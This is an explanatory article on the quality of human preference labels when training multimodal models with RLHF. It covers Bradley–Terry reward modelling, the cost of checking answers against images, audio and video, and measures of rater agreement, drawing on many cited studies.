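# Human feedback quality when checking an answer means inspecting images, audio or video

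## Rating answers about images, recordings and video

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a method of training AI models on people's judgements of the models' answers. People called raters compare answers to the same question and record which one is better. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answers raters chose. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which handled only text when it was released in 2022. Developers now also apply it to models that take in photographs, sound recordings and video.

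To check whether an answer about a photograph, recording or film is true, the rater has to look at the photograph, listen to the recording or watch the film. This can take far longer than reading the answer, and a rater can submit a judgement without doing it. The form of the evidence (text, image, audio or video) is its medium, though research papers mostly use the word "modality".

### From a street photo to a changed model

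Suppose a user uploads a photo of a street and asks for a description. The photo shows a woman with a small brown dog, a brick bakery, two parked cars and a lamp post. The model writes two descriptions:

- Description A: "A woman walks a dog past a bakery. Two cars stand at the kerb."
- Description B: "A woman strolls with her small brown dog past a brick-fronted bakery. Two cars stand at the kerb, and a blue bicycle leans against the lamp post beside them."

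Everything in B is true except the bicycle, which the model made up. B is also more pleasant to read.

A rater sees the photo, the question and both descriptions, and clicks on the better description. That click is a preference label. A rater who looks at the lamp post in the photo will probably choose A, but one who only reads the descriptions may well choose B, because nothing in its wording suggests that the bicycle is a mistake.

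The developer then uses the label in a training process that Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides into three steps. First, the developer starts with a model that can already follow users' questions. Second, the developer uses the labels to train another model, the reward model, to score answers. Third, the original model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

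For questions about pictures, the reward model receives the picture along with the question and the answer. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2024) stored each label as an image, a prompt, two answers and the number of the preferred answer in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, an early application of RLHF to images. This record doesn't show whether the rater looked at the image, so a careless rater and one who studied it for a minute produce identical labels if they choose the same answer.

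One mistaken label does little harm because the reward model learns from thousands of labels, but a pattern of mistakes is more serious. If raters often prefer descriptions with an extra object, whether or not the object is there, the reward model can learn to score such descriptions higher, even for photos no rater has seen. Training the original model on those scores then rewards it for mentioning objects that aren't there. Some developers skip the reward model and train the original model directly on the comparisons, as Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) did in *RLHF-V*, but the training signal still comes from people's judgements.

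### How a label becomes a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of comparisons between pairs. It assigns each answer a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Suppose the reward model currently scores description A at 1.5 and description B at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73, or 73 percent. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction because, as Lambert points out, only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50 percent.

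Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' labels. For each label, the algorithm computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, which had a probability of 73 percent, the penalty is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If the rater chose B, which had a probability of only 27 percent, the penalty is about 1.31, and the algorithm raises B's score and lowers A's. Suppose ten raters compare the descriptions of the street photo and seven choose B, the one with the invented bicycle. The scores fit those labels best when B's score is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher than A's.

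The formula models which answer raters choose. It has no term for whether an answer is true, so truth matters only as far as it affects raters' choices. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in the data is the better of those on offer but may still be wrong. For example, a comparison of two descriptions of a photo can yield a usable label even if both descriptions contain errors.

### Claims, grounding and fluency

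A claim is one checkable statement within an answer. Description B contains several: there is a woman with a dog, the dog is small and brown, the bakery has a brick front, two cars stand at the kerb, and a blue bicycle leans against the lamp post. A claim is grounded if the image, recording or video supports it. Otherwise it is ungrounded, and is also called a hallucination. An answer is fluent if it is well written, detailed and confident, whether or not it is true. Good answers are both fluent and grounded, but description B is fluent with one ungrounded claim.

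Researchers define "hallucination" differently. In *OmniHallu*, a system for detecting such errors, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) count an answer as hallucinated if any claim in it contradicts the input or lacks support there. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) instead counts an answer as hallucinated if it conflicts with the input or with established knowledge about the world. If a description of a street photo correctly adds that the bakery opened in 1921, the claim passes the survey's test but fails the one in *OmniHallu*, because the photo does not support it. Support in the evidence is the more useful test for studying rating, because a rater can settle it by looking or listening.

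Yang and colleagues sort errors into four types that apply to every medium. The bicycle is an object error. Describing a brown dog as black would be an attribute error, putting a bakery on the wrong side of the street a relation error, and saying a woman "has just bought bread" when the photo doesn't show it an event error. Answers in their collection averaged 4.2 claims for images, 5.6 for video and 3.5 for audio. Even with so few claims, a rater has to check every one before passing an answer as free of hallucination, but can stop after finding a false one.

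A false claim about an image may not change the answer's conclusion. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a large set of human judgements about images and video, gives an example in which two models were asked whether California has a higher value than Alaska on a map of poverty rates. Both correctly answered yes, but one read California's shading as the 8.7 to 10.3 percent band and the other misread it as 10.4 to 14.4 percent. The annotators ranked the second answer lower, though the two would have tied if they had checked only the yes.

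### Three different rating tasks

Papers on "multimodal" feedback cover at least three kinds of work, and a finding about one need not hold for another.

The main subject here is the judging of text answers about an image, recording or video that the model is given. In the *MM-RLHF* project, more than 50 annotators spent two months scoring answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the visual content and ethics, then ranking them, which produced over 120,000 comparison pairs. For the image test set in *You Only Judge Once* (2026), people ranked the answers of eight models to each of 240 prompts about pictures that users had uploaded.

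Other raters judge images, video or speech that a model has generated from a text prompt. *VA-Judger* (2026) is a reward model for generated video with sound, and it follows similar reward models for generated images and silent video. Raters for *PhyGround* (2026), a test of whether generated videos obey physical laws, had to watch each video at least once before rating it. The rule suits this task, since a rater who hasn't watched the video has only the prompt to judge. When the answer is text about a video, a rater can form an opinion of it without playing the video.

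*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) compared how people judge the same responses when they read them and when they hear them. The study took 100 exchanges from text conversations, each with two candidate responses, and randomly assigned people to read the responses or hear a synthetic voice speak them. Listeners had to play each response in full before they could replay it. They took 136 seconds per trial on average, against 79 for readers, and the two groups favoured the same response in only 53 of the 100 cases, about what chance would give. The 136 seconds reflect the time needed to hear and judge a spoken answer, not to check an answer against a recording. The audio contained the same words as the text and provided no evidence for or against them.

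Checking is therefore laborious mainly for answers about media supplied with the question. Studies of generated media and spoken answers are still relevant when they measure something the tasks share, such as how long people pay attention to sound and video, how tired they get and how much they agree with one another.

### Why checking is not reading

Raters can read text at their own pace. A rater comparing two written descriptions can skim one in a few seconds, jump back to a phrase and check it side by side with the other. The time this takes depends on the length of the answers and hardly at all on their subject, so four sentences about an hour of film take about as long to read as four sentences about a photo.

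How long a claim takes to check depends on the evidence and on how much of it the rater has to search. The street photo is easy to check because the whole scene is visible at once and description B says where the bicycle should be. If B had mentioned only "a bicycle in the background", the rater would have to search the entire photo, perhaps zooming in, before concluding that there was none. Claims about things that are absent generally take longer to check, because a rater can stop searching once they see a real bicycle but has to look everywhere an invented one might be.

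Sound is harder to check than images because a rater can't glance at a recording. To check the claim that one speaker interrupts another, the rater has to find the passage and play it at close to normal speed, possibly twice. Video combines the difficulties of images and sound. If a claim has no timestamp ("the cook adds salt before the onions"), the rater may have to search the whole video, and will have to watch to the end if the cook never adds salt.

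*PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026) is a test for model judges, which are AI models that rate answers in place of people. It is built from video collections of about 100 hours each, and the evidence for every question lies in two separate segments of a collection. Islam and Song made the wrong answers by changing visual details such as colours, gestures and the placing of objects, while keeping length and tone the same. They discarded any set of answers that two strong language models could both rank correctly from the text alone. This removes nearly every cue that a careful reader might use, so even a person with a transcript has to find the right minutes of video to judge the answers.

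Sun and colleagues told raters to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only to break ties. This is the right order of priorities, but raters cannot apply it without inspecting the image.

The central question is how preference labels change when an answer is easy to read but hard to check. Raters might check anyway. They might check less and make more random mistakes, in which case developers would need more labels to offset the noise. Or their mistakes might favour fluent answers, in which case more labels of the same kind would reinforce that bias in the reward model. A practical question is whether helping raters, such as with highlighted evidence, written criticism of the answer or a second review of a sample of their work, makes the labels more accurate at a price that developers will pay.

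### Why people still do the rating

Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of a label from a capable model at less than a cent. Human labels cost even more when annotators have to inspect media. In the *MM-RLHF* project, annotators took more than eight minutes on average for each question that called for a long answer about an image. *MSRL* (2026) trains reward models mostly on text comparisons because, it says, labelling large new multimodal datasets is prohibitively expensive. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without any human preference labels, by teaching it to score captions from the web above altered versions of them. It equalled or beat GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on three benchmarks.

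Accuracy is one reason to keep human raters. On the 100-hour collections, the best model judge picked the intended answer in 75.4 percent of pairs, while people agreed with the intended choice in 93.0 percent of a sample of 152. Plausible explanations can also mislead model judges, as one might suspect of hurried raters. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 14 model judges rejected an average of 42.4 percent of wrong answers about images, but only 29.7 percent when a plausible explanation was attached.

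Model judges do better on narrower questions. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two model judges that assessed single claims agreed with human annotators 82 to 95 percent of the time. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), where the judge had to decide whether a whole output was correct and many prompts asked for edits to an image or video, agreement was 70.8 percent, compared with about 50 percent by chance. Model judges seem good enough to take over part of the checking, particularly where someone has already split the answer into claims. They are poorly suited to the long and visually subtle cases in which human checking costs the most.

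Lambert suggests, as a rule of thumb, that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while data from models has low noise and high bias. Noise averages out over many labels, but bias remains in the dataset and carries over into the trained model. Lambert advises starting with AI feedback and expecting to add human feedback as a project grows, and leading developers still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. The rule comes from work on text, where raters usually have most of what they need on the page. If raters of images, recordings and video favour whichever answer reads best, their labels may lack the low bias that developers are paying for.

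## What checking costs in each medium

Verification cost is the time and effort a rater needs to find out whether the image, audio or video supports an answer's claims. The more time and effort checking takes, the more a rater saves by judging the answer on its wording alone.

### Locating, perceiving and deciding

Checking an answer takes three kinds of effort. Suppose the answer claims that a cook in a video adds salt before the onions. The rater first has to find the minute in which the cook seasons the pan. Then the rater has to make out what happens, perhaps playing the passage twice to see whether the white powder comes from the salt jar or the sugar jar. Finally, the rater has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, which is difficult if the cook adds a pinch before the onions and a spoonful after them.

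Finding the evidence in a long video can take much longer than the rest of the check. In *EGOMEMREASON*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 multiple-choice questions about week-long recordings from wearable cameras. For each question they measured "temporal certification", the amount of footage someone must search to find all the evidence. It averaged 25.9 hours, with the evidence in about five separate segments. The review tool showed the six annotators the relevant clips, so they didn't have to do that search. They still spent about 20 minutes on each question, though this includes judging the wrong options and revising faulty questions.

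A still image shows the whole scene at once, so perception matters more. *HalDec-Bench* (2026) notes that strong models' caption errors are often easy to miss at first glance. *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026) sorted errors by how hard people found them to spot. Five people had 15 seconds to locate the hallucinated word. An error counted as obvious if at least four of them found it and as elusive if at most two did. If exactly three found it, it counted as elusive only when the median response took longer than 12 seconds. Two errors about the same photo can therefore take quite different amounts of effort to check.

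Even a rater looking at the right evidence may be unable to decide. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), seven volunteers checked individual claims from image captions. They answered "uncertain" for 22 of 111 claims from one set of captions and 10 of 47 from another, about a fifth of each. The samples are small, and "uncertain" could mean that a volunteer couldn't make out the detail or that the claim was vague.

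### Reading, listening and talking

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared reading with listening in *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)*, while designing a faster way for people to describe images. Eight annotators answered five questions per image using written and spoken descriptions. Reading took 55.2 seconds and listening took 70.2 seconds. All the answers were right after reading, compared with 94 percent after listening.

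Checking text is faster than checking audio partly because people read faster than they listen. Shen and colleagues cite earlier measurements of 236 words a minute for reading and 161 for listening. Going back also takes less time in text. Readers spend 10 to 20 percent of their time rereading, whereas listeners in the experiment needed 2.2 replays on average to catch the details. This result is consistent with Broukhim and colleagues' study, in which listeners' trials took longer.

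With a transcript, a rater can check what somebody said as fast as they can read. A transcript is little help with claims about tone of voice or background noise, so the rater has to play the recording to check those.

Speech, at 161 words a minute, is slow to listen to but about three times as fast as typing. Annotators who described images aloud took 117 seconds per image and mentioned 46.7 details, while those who typed took 199 seconds and mentioned 33.2. Only four people used each method, so part of the gap may reflect who was in each group. Shen and colleagues conclude that annotators should read what others have written and speak their own additions, which software then transcribes.

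### Correcting an answer and answering the question

Describing or correcting an error often takes longer than finding it. In *EgoSPARK*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had twelve trained annotators review 2,500 questions about first-person videos. Each question came with an answer and machine-made labels for the events, hands, tools and objects that supported the answer. The median review took 64 seconds when the annotator passed everything unchanged and 201 seconds when the annotator edited the labels.

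Only 122 questions passed unchanged, and they may have been the simplest ones. The rejected questions give a second estimate of checking time, since annotators had no boxes to redraw for them either. Those reviews took between 74 and 134 seconds, depending on the reason for rejection. Checking this material seems to take one or two minutes, and correcting adds roughly another one or two.

*MRMR* (2025), which tests search through expert-level material with text and images, shows a similar gap. Annotating a question took 10 minutes on average, and validating the result took 4.

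The difficulty of a question doesn't determine how long its answer takes to check. Finding the moment in a film when a red umbrella appears may take an hour, but a rater can check the answer "at 41:20" in seconds. A child could answer "Does anyone speak after the door slams?", but confirming a "no" means listening to the end of the recording. The *EgoSPARK* questions are hard for AI models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 33 percent of the human-verified ones correctly, but a person can usually check a proposed answer within a few minutes.

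### One viewing can serve many claims

For a recording or video, the cost of checking ten claims is usually much less than ten times the cost of checking one, because the rater can check several claims in a single viewing. The total is roughly

$$T = W + \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

where *W* is the time needed to play every passage that at least one claim depends on, *n* is the number of claims, and *dᵢ* is the time needed to judge claim *i*. Passages that overlap count once in *W*.

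Suppose an answer about a three-minute recording includes the claims that a bell rings at 0:20 and a woman laughs at 0:25. A rater can check both by playing ten seconds of the recording. To check a further claim that nobody speaks after the laugh, the rater also has to play the remaining two and a half minutes. The rater can then judge other claims about that stretch without replaying it, provided they knew what to listen for.

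Checking many questions together can save a lot of time when the video is long. Ataallah, Gou and colleagues (2024) asked nine annotators to verify questions and answers about films and television episodes for *InfiniBench*, an early test of long-video understanding. The annotators read all the questions about a video and then watched it in full. A video of more than an hour had about 80 questions, which took 3 to 4 hours to verify, or 2¼ to 3 minutes each. Watching the video again for every question would have taken more than 80 hours.

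Answering some of the questions requires watching the whole video, even when they are asked alone. One asks for the order in which a character changes outfits during an episode, so someone who stops early could miss a change.

A rater can save time by watching a film once and answering several questions about it, but how much time this saves depends on how the developer assigns the questions. If 80 raters each receive one question about the same film, each of them has to watch it. A developer who wants many different raters, or many different videos, loses most of the time saved.

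### An illustrative example

The times in this example are invented. A rater checks three answers, each containing ten claims. The first answer is about a photo, the second about a three-minute recording and the third about a 30-minute video. The rater listens to the recording once at normal speed and watches the video once at 1.5 times normal speed.

| Evidence | Playing time | Judging ten claims | Total | Per claim |
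|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Photo | none | 10 × 5 s = 50 s | 50 s | 5 s |
| 3-minute recording | 180 s | 10 × 10 s = 100 s | 280 s | 28 s |
| 30-minute video | 1,200 s | 10 × 15 s = 150 s | 1,350 s | 135 s |

If each answer is about 100 words long, reading it takes about 25 seconds at 236 words a minute. Checking it takes twice as long as that for the photo, 11 times as long for the recording and more than 50 times as long for the video. At a wage of $20 an hour, the three checks cost about $0.28, $1.56 and $7.50.

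A preference label requires two answers. If the second also has ten claims, the rater has to judge twenty but still needs only one viewing, so checking takes 100 seconds for images, 380 for audio and 1,500 for video. The video check takes only 11 percent longer than it would for one answer. With a single claim to check, the times are 5, 190 and 1,215 seconds, so one short answer about a long video takes nearly as long to check as a detailed one.

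### Measured times

The photo figure looks realistic for simple judgements. For *DreamRealm* (2026), twelve annotators from professional data companies judged whether an image supported a response to a question about it. They judged 500 samples an hour, or one every 7.2 seconds, for CNY 0.0568 each (less than one US cent). They didn't have to settle every case, because the researchers discarded any sample an annotator was unsure about. Scoring and ranking several long answers about an image is much slower, and took eight minutes per question in the *MM-RLHF* project.

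For video, 15 seconds to judge a claim is probably too low. The median *EgoSPARK* review took 180 seconds, and the middle half of reviews took between 69 and 349. Kim and colleagues told annotators to watch each clip in full at no more than 1.5 times normal speed, but the typical clip lasted only 34 seconds, so one viewing at that speed would take about 23. Annotators spent most of their time examining details, deciding and making corrections. The reviews took 282 hours in total, an average of nearly seven minutes per question, so a developer who budgeted by the median would need more than twice the planned time.

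*NarrLV* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators took 3 to 6 minutes per video to compare pairs of AI-generated videos with their text prompt and answer three questions about each pair. Most of the models produced clips of 5 to 12 seconds. Even ten viewings of a 12-second clip take only two minutes, so the length of a video can be a poor guide to the time needed. All three annotators agreed on whether the scene and objects matched the prompt for only 158 of 600 pairs, which suggests that the judgments were also hard to make.

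*InfiniBench* supports the same conclusion. Its annotators spent about two minutes on each question, not counting an hour for watching the film. These tasks are more complicated than judging one plain claim, so they don't show that 15 seconds is impossible. Annotating long videos is slow and expensive even when researchers narrow the search. For *PlaylistEval*, human annotation took 7 to 11 minutes and cost about $4.70 per pair.

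Comparable times for checking answers or captions about audio are harder to find. In *ATTEST* (2026), people checked captions of recordings that averaged 67 seconds and contained about 54 labelled segments each. For every segment, they marked whether the caption, the timing and the source of the sound were correct. That makes about 160 judgements per recording, so listening to it once would be only a small part of the work.

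The closest available timings come from other listening tasks. In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), people chose between two pieces of music and listened to each for a median of 13.5 seconds and a mean of 22.8 seconds. A listener can form a preference after a few bars, but a rater checking that a piece contains no drums must hear all of it.

In *Doppelganger* (2026), people compared real sound effects with synthetic copies, completing 42 trials in about 12 minutes, or 17 seconds per trial. Each clip lasted 3.5 seconds, and most trials involved seven clips. Playing every clip once would take about twelve and a half minutes, so the listeners must have decided while listening or cut some clips short. Playing time limited how fast they could work, unlike in *NarrLV*. Neither study measured how long it takes to check a statement about a recording, so the 10 seconds per claim in the example remains a guess.

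### A glimpse, a faint sound and "his left"

Suppose an answer says that a cat crosses the street at some point in a 90-minute film, and the cat is visible for one second. Once the rater finds the cat, they can confirm the answer almost immediately, but watching the whole film at 1.5 times normal speed takes an hour. If the cat is equally likely to appear at any point, a rater who stops on seeing it will need half an hour on average. If the model invented the cat, the rater will need the full hour.

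The rater could play the film at four times normal speed and finish in under 25 minutes, but the cat would then be on screen for only a quarter of a second, and the rater might miss it. The time needed to check an answer therefore always depends on how certain the rater has to be. By limiting the playback speed, Kim and colleagues in effect set a minimum level of certainty for their annotators.

A rater may know exactly where to listen for a faint sound and still not hear it. If an answer claims that a dog barks in the distance at 0:42, the rater can put on headphones, turn up the volume and replay the passage, but after five attempts a sixth is unlikely to help. *MuLA-Bench* (2026), a test of long recordings in 16 languages, gave reviewers the timestamp and a short clip of the relevant audio, and still let them answer "unintelligible audio". Without that option, a rater who can't make out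 the sound has to guess.

Seeing a picture of a sound can help annotators check it. Annotators for *TACOS* (2025), a collection of captions for short recordings, saw the waveform and a spectrogram, which shows the frequencies in a sound over time. They could also see the tags and descriptions that accompanied each recording on the website Freesound. The researchers accepted a risk that annotators would rely on this text more than on what they heard. For example, an annotator who sees the tag "dog" could easily mistake a faint thud for a bark.

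A claim about an image can also be hard to check when everything in the image is clearly visible. Suppose a man faces the camera with a cup in his left hand, so the cup appears on the right of the frame. "The cup is on the left" is true from his point of view and false from the viewer's. Looking longer won't settle which point of view to use. All the effort goes into that decision, and two careful raters may reach opposite verdicts.

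A written rule can remove most of this effort, because the developer writes it only once. Under Kim and colleagues' rules for the timing of events, annotators corrected a start or end point that was off by a second or more and left differences of up to half a second alone. First-person video also avoids much of the left–right problem, since the viewer sees the scene from the camera wearer's position.

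### When the user cannot see the image

How hard an answer is to check depends on the person checking it as well as on the evidence. Blind people who use AI to describe photographs cannot check a description by looking, and raters are in a similar position when a recording is in a language they don't understand.

Blind users can check an answer by feeling the object, retaking the photo from another angle, trying a second app or asking a sighted person. Such checks need another person, device or trip, and a second app does not always settle the question, as *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) points out in a review of earlier work. One person interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (2026) caught an error in a measurement only because they knew the subject. People often turn to AI because they have no other source, which also leaves them with nothing to compare its answer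 with.

Some aids designed for sighted users do not help blind people. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) gives the example of heatmaps, coloured overlays that explain an AI system's output but that a blind person cannot see. It also cites a study in which blind participants became more sceptical of AI errors when they explored images by touch instead of reading AI captions.

Good and bad answers can seem much alike to people who can't check them. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people evaluated answers by GPT-4V, Gemini and human experts. Sighted evaluators who had the image rated Gemini's answers significantly lower for correctness and helpfulness, saying they contained wrong information. The blind and low-vision group found all three kinds of answer highly plausible, with an average rating of 0.84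 out of 1. Plausibility and correctness ratings aren't directly comparable, but the errors that lowered Gemini's scores in the sighted group had little visible effect on the other group's ratings.

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) reports a study in which 15 blind or low-vision participants had up to four minutes per image to point out unreliable claims. When given a single description per image, they flagged only 24 claims, an average of 0.53 per image. They flagged 13 of these for lack of detail and another 5 for tentative wording. This suggests they judged the descriptions partly by how detailed and confident they were, which are marks of fluency. A sighted rater who never opens the image has little else to judge by.

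The same participants caught many more errors when they could compare descriptions from different models. Chen and colleagues collected nine descriptions of each image from three models and combined them into a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed. With this summary, participants flagged 2.62 claims per image in the same four minutes. Correct flags rose from 7 to 63, and mistaken flags rose from 5 to 13. Participants based almost all their flags on inconsistencies between descriptions. An error that all three models make produces no inconsistency, so this method cannot reveal it.

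## Rater accuracy and rater agreement

Accuracy is how often a rater's judgement matches what the evidence shows, and agreement is how often raters give the same judgement, right or wrong. Agreement is easier to measure, because it only takes two raters judging the same answers. To measure accuracy, a researcher also has to know which answers contain errors, often because someone planted the errors.

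Suppose nine raters compare two answers about a 30-minute video. Answer A is supported by the video, while Answer B reads better but describes an event that never happens. The raters agree perfectly whether they all watch the video and pick A or all skip it and wrongly pick B because it is better written.

Disagreement between raters is more informative about their accuracy than agreement is. If a comparison has one right answer and two raters choose differently, at least one is wrong. Two raters who disagree on 30 out of 100 such comparisons make at least 30 errors between them, so their average accuracy is at most 85 percent. High agreement, however, doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy.

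### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two raters, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the share of items on which the raters agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

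Suppose two raters check 100 claims and agree on 90. If each marks half the claims as grounded, they would agree on 50 by chance, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80. If each marks 90 claims as grounded, they would agree on 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), and kappa is 0.44. When most claims are grounded, raters can agree on nearly all of them and still have a modest kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that researchers observe, *Dₒ*, with the disagreement they would expect by chance, *Dₑ*:

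$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, but it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It can also treat scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5.

Neither measure would identify the nine raters who skipped the video. If they all choose the better-written answer, and it appears on the left half the time, chance agreement is 50 percent, observed agreement is 100 percent and kappa is 1. Kappa corrects for agreement that comes from how often raters use each label, but not for agreement that comes from a shared shortcut.

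Some papers report the correlation between raters as if it were agreement. But a rater who always scores one point higher than a colleague correlates perfectly with that colleague and never gives the same score. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) found that their own raters correlated more than they agreed. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated, from 1 to 5, how well emojis chosen by eight AI models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Their scores were weakly correlated, at about 0.17, but their averages were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and an alpha of 0.014 put their agreement close to chance.

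### Averaging several raters

Ratings vary partly because the answers differ and partly because raters differ in strictness and judge inconsistently. The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, is the share of the variance that comes from the answers. If the variance between answers is *σₛ²* and the rest is *σₑ²*, the ICC of a single rater is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

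Averaging the scores of *k* raters leaves the first quantity alone and divides the second by *k*, provided the raters' errors are independent. The ICC of the average is then

$$\mathrm{ICC}_k = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2/k} = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Broukhim and colleagues measured a single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.312 among people who listened to spoken responses, with an average of 9.2 raters per response. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of their averaged ratings is 9.2 × 0.312/(1 + 8.2 × 0.312), or about 0.81. Reliability would be 0.58 with three raters and 0.89 with 18, so the second nine raters add much less than the first nine.

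The same formula fits the emoji ratings, where the ICC rises from 0.116 with a single rater to 0.282 with three. The three annotators favoured different models, and only more annotators can average out that kind of variation. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a reliable ranking of the models would take 27 annotators with the existing 290 sentences. With three annotators, no number of sentences would be enough. Dropping one of the three changed the top-ranked model in two cases out of three. One annotator's score rose by about a third of a point for each extra emoji, while another's didn't rise.

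Raters' errors are less likely to be independent when checking an answer takes a lot of effort. If nine raters skip the video, their shared liking for fluent answers makes some answers score consistently higher than others. The ICC includes this difference in *σₛ²*, just as it would include a difference in correctness. A bigger panel then gives a more reliable measurement of fluency. Developers who buy nine ratings per answer to reduce noise would see a high ICC and have no reason to suspect a problem.

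A low ICC can also mislead, because it doesn't always mean that raters disagreed more. In a follow-up experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, listeners heard the preceding conversation in a single synthetic voice, and their single-rater ICC was 0.032. The variance due to raters and noise was about 364, lower than the 520 in the main audio group on the same prompts. But 10 of the 22 listeners hardly varied their scores, and the variance between responses fell from 108.6 to 11.9, so raters and noise accounted for nearly all of the variance that remained.

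### The same replies, read and heard

The main experiment by Broukhim and colleagues compared agreement between readers and listeners who judged the same 100 pairs of responses. The researchers recruited 106 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants, and assigned 53 to read and 53 to listen. Twelve failed an opening test in which one of two responses was nonsense, leaving 94. For each of up to 20 conversations, participants scored both responses from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, then stated a preference or a tie.

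Listeners agreed with one another about as well as readers did. The single-rater ICC was 0.312 for audio and 0.241 for text, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.094). Averaging over about nine raters raised the ICC to 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text. By the researchers' thresholds, one rater gives poor reliability, three or four give moderate reliability, and nine give good reliability for audio and nearly good reliability for text. Listening took longer, but participants rated the two tasks as equally difficult.

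In the experiment, Krippendorff's alpha for the stated preferences was 0.010 for audio and 0.031 for text. These low values aren't alarming, because the researchers recorded each preference as "A", "tie" or "B" but presented the responses to different people in different orders. Two people who liked the same response could therefore receive opposite letters.

Readers and listeners preferred the same response for 53 of the 100 prompts, but much of the mismatch on the rest could be noise rather than an effect of hearing a response instead of reading it. For each prompt, the researchers averaged the scores within each group and took the higher-scoring response as the winner. When they split a single group into random halves, using subsets of 30 prompts, the halves picked the same winner only 54 to 56 percent of the time. Each half has fewer raters than the full group, so its average scores are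 noisier.

Listening probably does change preferences for some prompts, but the 53 percent figure is a poor estimate of how often. A statistical model fitted the scores significantly better when it let the effect of listening vary by prompt. The winner changed in 68 percent of cases for prompts that made sense only with the previous turn of the conversation, compared with 35 percent for other prompts.

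A panel with an ICC of 0.81 can be this unsure of its winners because the ICC covers all 200 responses, including good and bad responses to quite different prompts. A preference label depends only on the gap between two responses to the same prompt, which is often small. One rater chosen at random matched the full panel's winner on about 60 percent of prompts in either medium. That figure is more relevant than the ICC for someone training a reward model on comparisons.

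When readers stated a preference, their two scores differed by 41.7 points on average, compared with 27.9 for listeners. The voice may partly explain this, since the difference between audio and text was smaller with a more expressive voice. A developer who used a cut-off chosen for text to turn scores into labels would record too many audio preferences as ties.

Participants also scored the second response about 2.6 points higher than the first. This recency effect was similar for readers and listeners, so it seems to come from receiving responses one after the other, which both groups did. Longer responses got higher scores in both groups, but the effect was about 40 percent larger for readers. The evidence for this difference is thin (p = 0.045). It may arise because listeners can't skim a response or see at a glance how long it is.

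Listening can hide a mistake. In one case, a prompt asked for a six-month professional wrestling story, and one response broke off partway, with its champion crowned after three months. Readers gave it 44.9 and the alternative 72.9, while listeners gave it 90.1 and the alternative 72.6. One listener praised it for telling "a much better story". Listeners noticed that the response broke off but missed that it had ignored the six-month structure, which is hard to keep track of over 72 seconds of speech. In another case, listeners were the harsher judges. A film recommendation continued into an invented piece of dialogue, which readers disregarded as "extra junk" but listeners marked down severely. Both cases come from the three largest disagreements among the 100 prompts, so they are weak evidence of what usually happens.

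These listeners had no recording to check the replies against, and the replies had no answer key, so the experiment measures agreement and preference but not accuracy. Raters who had to search an hour of audio for evidence might agree much less, because only some would find it, or much more, if they all gave up and judged the replies by their wording.

### Planted errors in answers about images

For *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions about photographs in each of four languages (Chinese, English, French and Italian) and wrote answers in the style of an AI model, each with one deliberate mistake. The writers seem to have been members of the research team, since seven of the paper's authors are credited with creating data. Mistakes included invented objects, wrong descriptions, misread signs and wrong counts. A mistake could concern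 something in the background, but an annotator had to be able to find it from the photo alone. Translation into the other languages, with corrections by hand, brought the total to 1,600 answers.

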